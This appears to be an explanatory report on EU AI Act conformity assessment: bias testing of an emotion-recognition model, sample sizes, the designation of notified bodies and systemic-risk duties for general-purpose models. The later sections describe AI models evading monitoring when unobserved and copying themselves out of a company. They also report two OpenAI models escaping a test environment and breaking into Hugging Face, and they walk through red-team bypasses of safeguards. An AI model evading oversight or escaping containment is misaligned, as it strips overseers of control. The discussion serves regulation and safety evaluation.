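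The researchers could not test fairness at first because the images had no labels for gender, race or age. They generated labels with another program, FairFace, and found that white and middle-aged faces dominated. They then added a third set of images, simulated bad lighting and head coverings, and trained a network with over 300,000 adjustable parameters instead of about 1,700.

| Measurement | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
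|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (lower is more decisive) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for female and male faces | no labels | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | no labels | nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | no labels | 45.61% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions because its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum and they considered the gaps between groups acceptable. The conclusion depends heavily on that judgement, as the result for older people shows. The researchers left that result as it was because they found no more training data and older people are not the installation's main audience, but they added that other uses would require a solution first. Their decision seems reasonable for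 an art installation, but the same model with the same test report should fail an assessment for use in a care home.

Some of the improvement is also less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers tested the two models on different sets of images, so the 14-point gain in accuracy is not a like-for-like comparison. Higher confidence is not always better. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all test images, the improved model is overconfident by about ten points, since it is right only 68% of the time. An assessor would want to know whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

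Autischer and colleagues say that their assessment does not establish legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the conformity assessment that leads to an EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. It would have to check that the use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes. Because emotion recognition comes under biometrics in Annex III, the provider would currently have to go to a notified body.

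### How many trials are enough?

Group results like these mean little without the number of cases in each group. With 1,000 female and 1,000 male faces, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about 4 percentage points, more than the 3.56-point gap in the table.

Rare errors need far more cases. Suppose a company claims that its face recognition system wrongly matches fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, and its test produces no errors at all. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

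(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without an error, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 error-free trials.

In their work on software that inspects medical devices for defects, Zanon Diaz and colleagues give the exact formula for the number of test samples needed: *n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability). For 95% confidence and 99.9% reliability, *n* is 2,995. For 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which they describe as typical for high-risk inspections, it is 299.

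The company needs this many trials for every group its claim covers. Five age bands take about 15,000 trials, and covering every combination of those bands with two genders and three ethnic groups takes about 90,000. A single error in a group raises that group's requirement from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 photographs of the same 100 people are not enough.

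For some systems, very few real test cases exist. A heart valve manufacturer may not have 299 defective valves to test its inspection software on. Zanon Diaz and colleagues note that accepted practice allows artificial defects where real ones are unavailable, but the test then shows only how well the software finds artificial defects.

Even an error rate of 0.1% can be too high. At a station with 50,000 passengers a day, that rate means 50 false matches a day, and the police may stop some of these people.

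### Can a technical threshold protect a fundamental right?

Some lawyers would object to this approach, arguing that respect for rights can't be measured the way an error rate can. Whether a hiring practice discriminates can depend on its aim, on whether the employer had a less harmful alternative and on the circumstances of the person affected. A court weighs these things in a particular case after hearing both sides, while a standards committee that sets a threshold has to weigh them in advance, without seeing the thousands of cases the threshold will apply to.

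Even the choice of what to measure involves a value judgement. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. The CV tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are the same for men and women. The shortlist contains 40 qualified and 10 unqualified men, but 16 qualified and 16 unqualified women. This means 80% of the shortlisted men are qualified but only 50% of the women, and recruiters may learn to distrust the women on the list. Unless the tool makes no errors, the firm can equalise these percentages only by accepting different error rates for men and women. Equal percentages and equal error rates are both sensible definitions of fairness, and testing the tool cannot settle which one to use.

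Defenders of testing can still reply that a test can reveal a violation even if it can't prove that there is none. A rejected applicant can't know whether the tool would have ranked the same CV higher under a different name, but a tester can find out by submitting a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The Act also doesn't rely on thresholds alone. Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights whether or not anyone can measure them, and Article 27 requires public bodies and some other deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Equality law still applies too, so an applicant can sue an employer whose tool passed every test.

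This reply is a good defence of testing but a weaker defence of the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission cites a standard on bias, an authority that suspects a tool that meets it of discrimination has to prove that the tool does not conform to the Act, starting from the metric the committee chose. Standards could limit this by specifying what providers must measure and disclose for each group, and by requiring them to justify the remaining gaps for each intended use. However, that would leave more to judgement, and the Commission's checklist requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

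## How does a national authority decide who may certify AI?

Whoever tests a high-risk AI system has to judge, for example, whether a gap in performance between age groups is acceptable and whether 300 trials are enough. Where the law requires a notified body, an organisation approved in advance by a national authority makes these judgements. Before approving an organisation, the authority examines it, and above all whether its staff could find a fault that a provider has missed or hidden.

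### From application to designation

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 28*, and can have several. Germany will use the authorities that already approve certifiers in each product sector, unless its government or parliament decides otherwise, according to *Notification* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The Bundesnetzagentur already approves certifiers for radio equipment, so it is also responsible for approving those for AI in radio equipment.

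The procedure runs as follows:

1. The certifier applies in the member state where it is established. It states which assessment procedures it wants to carry out and for which types of AI system. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, in which the national accreditation body attests that it meets Article 31. Without a certificate, it must supply all the documents that the authority needs to verify this, under Article 29 as reprinted by ai-act-law.eu.
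2. The notifying authority assesses the applicant against Article 31. The member state may leave this work, and the later monitoring, to its accreditation body. The people who take the final decision must not be the ones who carried out the assessment.
3. If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. It specifies the types of AI system and encloses the evidence of competence.
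4. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if there is an accreditation certificate, and two months if there is not. If one of them objects, the Commission consults the member state and the applicant and decides whether the authorisation is justified. The applicant may start work only if nobody objects in time or the Commission decides in its favour.
5. The Commission assigns the body an identification number and adds it to a public list, which it must keep up to date.

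Accreditation shortens the wait for objections by more than six weeks, though obtaining it takes time. It also gives the notifying authority an expert opinion that it might struggle to produce itself.

The authority monitors a notified body for as long as the body is active. If it has sufficient reason to think that the body no longer meets Article 31 or is neglecting its duties, Article 36 requires it to investigate without delay and hear the body's views. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is, and the body must tell the providers concerned within ten days. The authority must also review the certificates the body has issued, order it to suspend or withdraw any that were wrongly granted, and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months. Properly granted certificates can remain valid during a suspension,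 for example if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timetable for correcting the body's failings.

A certificate from any member state is valid throughout the EU market, and a provider may choose a notified body in any of them, so one lenient authority could lower the standard everywhere. Under Article 37, the Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the notification. If the state does not act, the Commission can do so itself.

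### What Article 31 requires

Under the Act, as reprinted by Osborne Clarke, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use those it needs for its own operations. They also may not do consultancy work that conflicts with their independence, so a firm that helps a provider write its technical documentation can't then certify that provider's system.

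These rules exclude many of the people who know the technology best, because they are building it. A notified body can hire them, and Article 31 sets no waiting period for a developer who becomes an assessor. The rules also leave in place the contractual relationship between provider and assessor, which Jacobs and colleagues report other scholars have criticised.

A certification body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff available. They need experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so legal or technical expertise alone is not enough. The body also needs secure IT, procedures to protect confidential information and, in most cases, liability insurance.

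A notified body may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it stays fully responsible for that work and must be competent enough to judge it. Suppose a laboratory reports that a face recognition system is 98% accurate. Someone at the notified body has to ask how many people from each group were in the test, and whether any of the photographs were also in the training data. A notifying authority can test for this competence fairly easily by giving the applicant a laboratory report with a serious flaw and seeing whether the applicant finds it.

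### The competence codes in Annex XIV

An organisation may be good at testing medical scanners but know nothing about systems that process speech. The Omnibus therefore added Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes. The applicant uses the codes to state what it can assess, and the authority uses them to set the limits of the designation. According to recital 43, the list should ensure that bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they have to assess.

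Eleven AIP codes stand for product sectors and follow the numbering of Section A of Annex I. Toys are AIP 0102, lifts AIP 0104, radio equipment AIP 0106 and medical devices AIP 0111. There is no AIP 0101 because machinery, formerly point 1, is no longer in Section A. Three AIB codes cover biometrics: remote identification (0201), categorisation (0202) and emotion recognition (0203). The CV tool from the earlier examples has no such code because no notified body will assess it.

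Eight AIH codes describe the underlying technology, and an authority can combine them with an AIP or AIB code. Annex XIV does not specify what an applicant must show for each code, and Article 31 gives only the general standard, so the notifying authorities will have to decide what evidence to require. The right-hand column gives examples of what they could reasonably ask for.

| Code | Technology | Possible evidence of competence |
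|---|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation | Traces a conclusion back through the rules and finds one that is missing or contradictory |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data | Finds a column that stands in for ethnic origin, or test records that leaked into training |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio | Tests with background noise, cheap microphones and regional accents |
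| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text | Tests in the languages of the countries where the product will be sold |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video | Tests with other cameras, angles and lighting, with results for each group |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment | Tests in simulation whether the system stays within the changes the provider planned |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models | Repeats the same input many times, attacks the system with hidden instructions and identifies what the model's supplier has not disclosed |
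| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI | Follows an agent through a long task and reconstructs why it took each step |

Diplomas and job descriptions are weak evidence for any of this. A practical examination would show more: the authority plants faults in a set of files and counts how many the applicant finds. It would need quite a lot of them. By the same arithmetic as for error-free trials, the authority has to see an applicant find 29 faults in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least nine in ten. An applicant that finds all four faults in a short examination has shown, at the same level of confidence, only that it catches at least 47% of them. (The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and about equally hard to find.)

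An authority probably can't run an examination of that size for every code. It could plant several faults in each file, rely on accreditation for part of the evidence, and watch the body's first real assessments closely.

### Emotion recognition from video

To certify software that reads viewers' emotions from video for market research, a testing laboratory needs code AIB 0203 for the use and AIH 0204 for the technology. If the software also analyses voices, the laboratory needs AIH 0202 as well. If a generative model interprets the video, the relevant technology code is AIH 0301, because codes AIH 0201 to 0205 exclude generative AI.

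For emotion recognition systems (AIB 0203), the authority should check that the laboratory has somebody who understands how weak the training labels are as ground truth. The labels usually record what an annotator thought a face expressed, and psychologists dispute how reliably faces reveal feelings. The laboratory also needs a lawyer who can recognise when the ban on emotion recognition at work applies.

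The art installation that Autischer and colleagues assessed would be a good test for AIH 0204, because its documentation did not show how uncertain the model's predictions were. The authority could give the applicant the model and the documentation and see whether they check the probabilities.

The laboratory also needs a lawful way to compare error rates across ethnic groups. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to test data, but the new Article 4a allows a provider to process data on ethnic origin for bias testing only if other parties do not receive or access the data. It is unclear whether a notified body counts as another party. A cautious laboratory could specify the method, have the provider run the analysis, and then check the code and the totals. The notifying authority should ask how the laboratory would make the comparison before designating it, because a laboratory without a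 lawful method can't test for ethnic bias, the most important fault here.

### Imaging software in a medical device

For software that finds tumours on scans, the codes are AIP 0111 and AIH 0204. The applicant will probably be a body that already certifies medical devices and has assessed this kind of software for years. It can reuse the documents from its existing designation, so the authority can concentrate on what the AI Act adds.

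Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, argues that this addition is manageable. The association's members already have substantial AI expertise, and it expects the difficulties to be mainly administrative and legal. This is plausible for image analysis, but the paper is less reassuring on fundamental rights, which it calls an additional focus alongside the health and safety that device law already covers. A body can estimate very well how often software misses a tumour without checking whether it misses tumours more often in women with dark skin. The authority could ask for the applicant's past files on AI devices and check how many report results separately for different patient groups.

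Team-NB also warns that remote access to patients' scans requires security measures and agreements that may prove too demanding for both sides. It adds that if a notified body has to run its own tests, it needs good data that the manufacturer has not already used, and such data are hard to get. An applicant for AIP 0111 should therefore be able to name its source of independent scans.

The code may not last. The TÜV-Verband (2026) warned in September, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, that the current reform of medical device law could take devices out of the AI Act. The association represents German inspection companies, which have a commercial interest in assessments under the Act.

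### Agents and AIH 0401

AIH 0401 is the hardest code to find evidence for, partly because its boundaries are unclear. It covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Most current agents are built on general-purpose models, and AIH 0301 covers systems based on such models. Annex XIV does not specify whether these agents need one code or both.

An agent in a radiology department might read a scan, fetch earlier scans from the archive and book a follow-up appointment. An assessor who knows only AIH 0204 can test how well the agent reads the scan, and knowledge of generative AI helps with the language model's errors. Neither kind of knowledge covers what happens when the agent fetches another patient's scan by mistake and bases every later step on it. To test this, the assessor needs a safe copy of the hospital's systems to run the agent in, complete logs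 of its actions, and enough runs to see rare chains of errors. The assessor must also check which actions the agent can take without a person's approval, and whether staff can stop it partway without leaving a booking or record incomplete or wrong.

A careful authority would ask for both AIH 0301 and AIH 0401 in this case, and would ask to see the applicant assess a working agent. It should be wary of giving AIH 0401 to a body whose experience is with a different new technology, because the code would also appear to qualify that body to assess agents. The Commission can add, move or withdraw codes by delegated act, and it would be sensible to add a separate code for agents early on.

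### Certifiers that already have a sectoral designation

Product sectors had their own notified bodies long before the AI Act. The Omnibus makes it easier for these bodies to be designated under the Act and temporarily allows them to assess AI.

The easier way, where sectoral law provides for it, is for a certifier to submit a single application to its sector's notifying authority and go through a unified assessment for both laws. If the member state has chosen a different notifying authority for the AI Act, the two authorities must cooperate. A body designated under several of the product laws applies only once for the AI Act, and the resulting designation covers all of them. The codes still matter, because skill in assessing AI in lifts is little evidence of skill in assessing AI in surgery. The authority should grant an AIP code only for a sector in which the applicant has shown that it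 can assess AI.

If a product law does not set up the single procedure, the AI Act does not create it, and the certifier has to apply separately. The certifier can still support its application with its existing documents and certificates.

The temporary right is in Article 43(3). A notified body under one of the product laws in Section A may assess high-risk AI before it has an AI Act designation. Its existing designation must already have included a check against four paragraphs of Article 31: those on independence, on conflicts of interest, on integrity and requisite competence, and on qualified staff. These bodies must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. (The date in the Commission's 2025 proposal was different, so older summaries can mislead.)

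BSI (2026), whose group includes a notified body for medical devices, considers that sectoral designation already covers independence, impartiality and integrity, but it does not list qualified staff. That condition matters most, because an authority that assessed a body for toys or gas appliances some years ago had little reason to ask about machine learning. BSI also pointed out that these conditions omit the Annex VII duty to carry out adequate tests when the provider's own are not good enough. The adopted Article 43(3) applies that duty to every such assessment, so a sectoral body may have to run tests without anyone having checked that it is equipped to do so.

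The end date of the temporary right is also unclear. Recital 18 describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, but Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying and does not cover pending applications. If the recital is followed, the power would lapse about six months before the requirements for AI in products start to apply on 2 August 2028. A body that applied in time but was still waiting for a decision would then have to stop just as demand rose. The article's wording allows a more generous reading, which is probably the better one because recitals do not bind in the way articles do. Manufacturers would be safer if the Commission confirmed that reading.

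### Is there enough time?

In a statement on the Omnibus, the association Team-NB argues that designation can begin only after the EU and the member states have adopted the necessary implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. That leaves about a year and a half for the bodies to be designated and then assess the devices. Team-NB complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused, and that one more year does not make up for this. The missing standards will also slow each assessment. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and, if policy does not change, a "failed implementation" for medical devices.

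The legislature's answer combines the later dates with the single application, the reuse of old documents and the temporary right. Under recital 18, certifiers can also apply at any time during and after the 18 months. The legislature softened the deadline for manufacturers too. Under recital 39, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the requirements apply can keep selling that model without a new certificate as long as the design does not change. The rush will therefore come from new devices and from old ones with significant design changes, which together make up much less than the whole market.

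This answer is reasonable but leaves little time to spare. AESIA reported waits of up to 18 months for medical device approval in Spain. To finish by August 2028, a manufacturer facing such a wait would have to join the queue in February 2027, about when Team-NB expects designation to begin. The temporary right makes this possible, but only at bodies whose earlier assessment meets the four conditions. Team-NB speaks for companies that would benefit from easier rules, but its forecasts have been right so far. In April 2025 it doubted that every member state would have its authorities in place by that August. By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine had designated both kinds of authority, twelve had taken some steps and six had designated none.

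One of Team-NB's concerns has eased. The association wrote its statement when the codes were still a proposal, but Annex XIV has been law since 27 July 2026. The remaining gaps are mostly national, in the laws, the authorities and the people needed to process applications.

### Systems under the AI Office

For high-risk systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment, Article 75(1e) also changes how a provider gets a notified body. Suppose a company trains its own general-purpose model, builds emotion recognition software on it and sells the software for market research. The company applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body designated under the AI Act. (The article names the AI Office and recital 35 the Commission, but the AI Office is part of the Commission.)

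The company can therefore no longer choose a lenient assessor. If the notified body does poor work, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect. The body keeps its designation, so it could continue to certify for other customers until its national authority or the Commission acts under Article 36 or 37.

The Commission has no certifiers of its own in this arrangement and relies on national authorities to designate competent ones. A mistake by one of those authorities can therefore affect an assessment made in the Commission's name.

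### How many bodies are there?

Probably very few bodies, and possibly none, have been designated under the AI Act as of late 2026. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, and the Commission must publish a list of the bodies that authorities have notified, but the commentary from 2026 gives no figure. The indirect evidence suggests a low number. The codes have existed only since July, two thirds of member states lacked at least one of the two authorities in June, and the medical device certifiers did not expect the procedures to begin before 2027.

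The shortage will affect biometrics first. The requirements for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than for products, and the temporary right doesn't cover them because it applies only to product laws. Providers can't assess their own systems until the standards or common specifications exist. If these are still missing on that date and no body holds the right AIB code, a company with a new emotion recognition product will have no ordinary way to put it on the market.

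The shortage does not affect police forces and immigration authorities in the same way, because the market surveillance authorities that assess their biometric systems have this role by law and do not go through the designation procedure. Nobody has to check beforehand whether the market surveillance authorities have the competence that the codes are meant to guarantee.

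## What must the developer of a model with systemic risk assess?

A company has to assess the systemic risks of its general-purpose AI model, and report its reasoning to the AI Office, only if the law classes the model as one "with systemic risk".

### Which models count

A model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

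The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve. But the figure of 10²⁵ stays the same until the Commission changes it, which Article 51 requires it to do when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Omnibus did not change the figure.

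The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate it before the main training run starts. A notification can therefore arrive before there is a finished model to test.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, for example actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have dealt with the risk, because a model with good safeguards still poses a risk that somebody must manage. The duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it agrees.

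The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reprints the criteria in Annex XIII, which start with the number of parameters, the data set and the training compute. The Commission also mentions capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months.

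Releasing a model as open source does not remove these duties. According to the European Commission, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model generally becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives the training compute *C*:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

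*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is above the threshold:

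6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data is below it:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The smaller model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so putting their total number of parameters into the formula would give too high a figure.

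A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over 23 days.

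The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. If a company estimates 8 × 10²⁴, the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, so a company in this range needs to keep counting compute during training. It must include the compute it spent on generating private synthetic data, including data it threw away. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distilled the new one.

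A compute threshold can miss a capable model, partly because the count excludes parent models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and can acquire much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Better algorithms also produce a more capable model from the same compute. And the count stops at deployment, although users can later make a model much more capable by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer.

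The threshold also covers too many models. A badly trained model can use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still be mediocre, and as leading companies use more compute, 10²⁵ will cover more models well behind the frontier. The guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Its advantage is that a company can calculate it before the model exists, whereas benchmarks can only be run on an existing model. Companies can rebut the classification of harmless models above the threshold, which works reasonably well. The Commission can designate dangerous models below it, but this is a weaker remedy because the Commission first has to find out about them.

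### The four duties in Article 55

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely:

- It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- It assesses and mitigates systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
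- It tracks serious incidents and reports them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- It protects the model and the infrastructure it runs on against cyberattacks.

The article does not specify how dangerous a model may be, which tests to run or how long they should take. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts, turns the article's duties into ten commitments.

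### What a company does under the Code

**Framework.** The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that covers all its models. It describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and when during development the company will run quick tests. The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

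**Risk identification.** The company then lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and determines which are systemic. The Code's examples include discrimination, concentration of power and animal welfare. The company must include four specific risks for every model, and it writes scenarios of how each of these four harms could occur.

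The Code names many test methods without assigning them to particular risks. The right-hand column shows which evidence would suit each one.

| Compulsory risk | What it covers | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes attacks or accidents much easier or much worse | Comparisons of what people achieve with and without the model, using harmless stand-in tasks |
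| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Tests of whether the model can evade oversight or copy itself, and of whether it tries to |
| Cyber offence | The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale | Attacks on simulated networks, and comparisons with human experts |
| Harmful manipulation | The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Experiments with volunteers over long conversations, and monitoring of real use |

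For weapons and cyberattacks, the main question is how much the model would help someone who wants to do harm. The risk of losing control of a model also depends on the model's tendencies. A model may be able to disable its monitoring but never try, or may try only when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence about loss of control than about the other risks.

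Manipulation is hard to measure because a small effect on each person can matter in a large population. If a model changes the vote of one person in 200, it changes 50,000 votes among 10 million people. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift in an evenly divided electorate. Most companies will have to infer the effect from smaller studies of stronger persuasion and watch what happens after release.

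**Analysis.** For each risk, the company collects background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could unfold and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The testers must bring out the model's full ability ("elicitation") at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They need suitable tools, enough computing power and access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

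**Acceptance.** The company compares the results with its risk tiers. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities, make them measurable and include at least one the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin, because tests may miss something, the model may improve after the assessment and safeguards may fail. It may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

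**Mitigation.** If a risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or restrict access to vetted users. It must also protect the model's parameters against theft, since a thief could remove the other safeguards. The defences must hold at least against insiders and against a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, because a model might try to copy itself out of the company. A company is exempt from these security requirements if a more capable model is already free to download.

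**Model Report.** By the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and lists the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report contains all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation so that a reader can see what the model did. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim version without delay. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months. The company publishes a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

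**External evaluation.** Independent outsiders must also test the model unless the company looks early for qualified evaluators and can't find any, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give outside researchers free access, and it may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. It may normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days. Suitable evaluators are still scarce. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence evaluators should have.

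A second exemption applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference can be a model put on the market before July 2025, even if it was never assessed under the Code, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This saves pointless work on small updates, but it also means a company can skip outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that nobody tested thoroughly.

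**Incident reports.** The deadline for a first report runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its own escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

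The company submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It sends these reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. Such a breach would seem to fall under the five-day reporting deadline. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a company could argue that it need not report what an unreleased model does. The Commission's guidelines support the opposite reading, because they count a model's lifecycle from the start of its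 main training run.

### From a threat scenario to a release decision

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at programming. Its staff consider a scenario in which a criminal gang with ordinary computer skills uses the model to attack water companies. From past incidents and interviews with security experts, they conclude that such gangs can often get a foothold in a network but rarely take it over. They should therefore test whether the model can take over a network for a gang that already has a foothold.

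The company's framework sets a tier at a 20% success rate in attacks on a simulated company network. A model above that rate needs strong safeguards before release. The testers take a version of the model without safeguards, give it tools the gang could afford and run the attack 100 times. The model succeeds 10 times.

A rate of 10% looks comfortable, but after only 100 runs the true rate could be as high as about 18% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The company also knows that its earlier models became about half as successful again in the months after release, as users built better tools around them. It adds the same allowance here:

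18% × 1.5 = 27%

The company therefore treats the model as having reached the tier. It trains the model to refuse such requests, filters its outputs and limits the most advanced security functions to vetted firms. Outside testers then spend four weeks trying to get around these measures. They find one way through, which the company closes, and then find no others.

After a second assessment, the company releases the model through its own servers. It does not publish the parameters, because anybody who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. In the Model Report it writes that its justification would no longer hold if somebody published a reliable way to bypass the filters, or if new tools raised the unprotected model's success rate to 50%.

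The decision depended heavily on the safety margin. If the company had allowed for an improvement of 10% instead of 50%, the result would have been just under 20%, and it could have released the model without the extra safeguards. The Code requires the company to explain its margin but does not set a minimum.

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, before the Code existed, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold in its own framework, but could no longer rule this out.

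In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). 高 reports that the company's practices include tests before release, a network of outside testers and "system cards", which describe a model and its test results. These overlap with the Code's requirements because the Code drew on what leading companies were already doing. A company's own comparison can show that it has a procedure for each commitment, but an outsider would need the full Model Report to judge how well the procedures work.

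### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as PPC Land reported, and it is still not on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

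Meta and the other developers that have not signed the Code of Practice have the same duties under Article 55 as those that have. Non-signatories must show by other adequate means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

For a signatory, the Commission concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code, and it may take the commitments into account when it sets a fine. But the Code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company could carry out every step and still break the law if the Commission found that its assessment was inadequate. The 3% limit on fines for model providers rises to €15 million where that is the higher amount. (Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given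 pointers on how to comply* (2025) gives a maximum of 7%, but that limit applies to banned AI practices.)

The Code is also meant to apply only until harmonised standards for these models exist. The Commission could make it generally valid throughout the EU through an implementing act.

### Developers set their own limits

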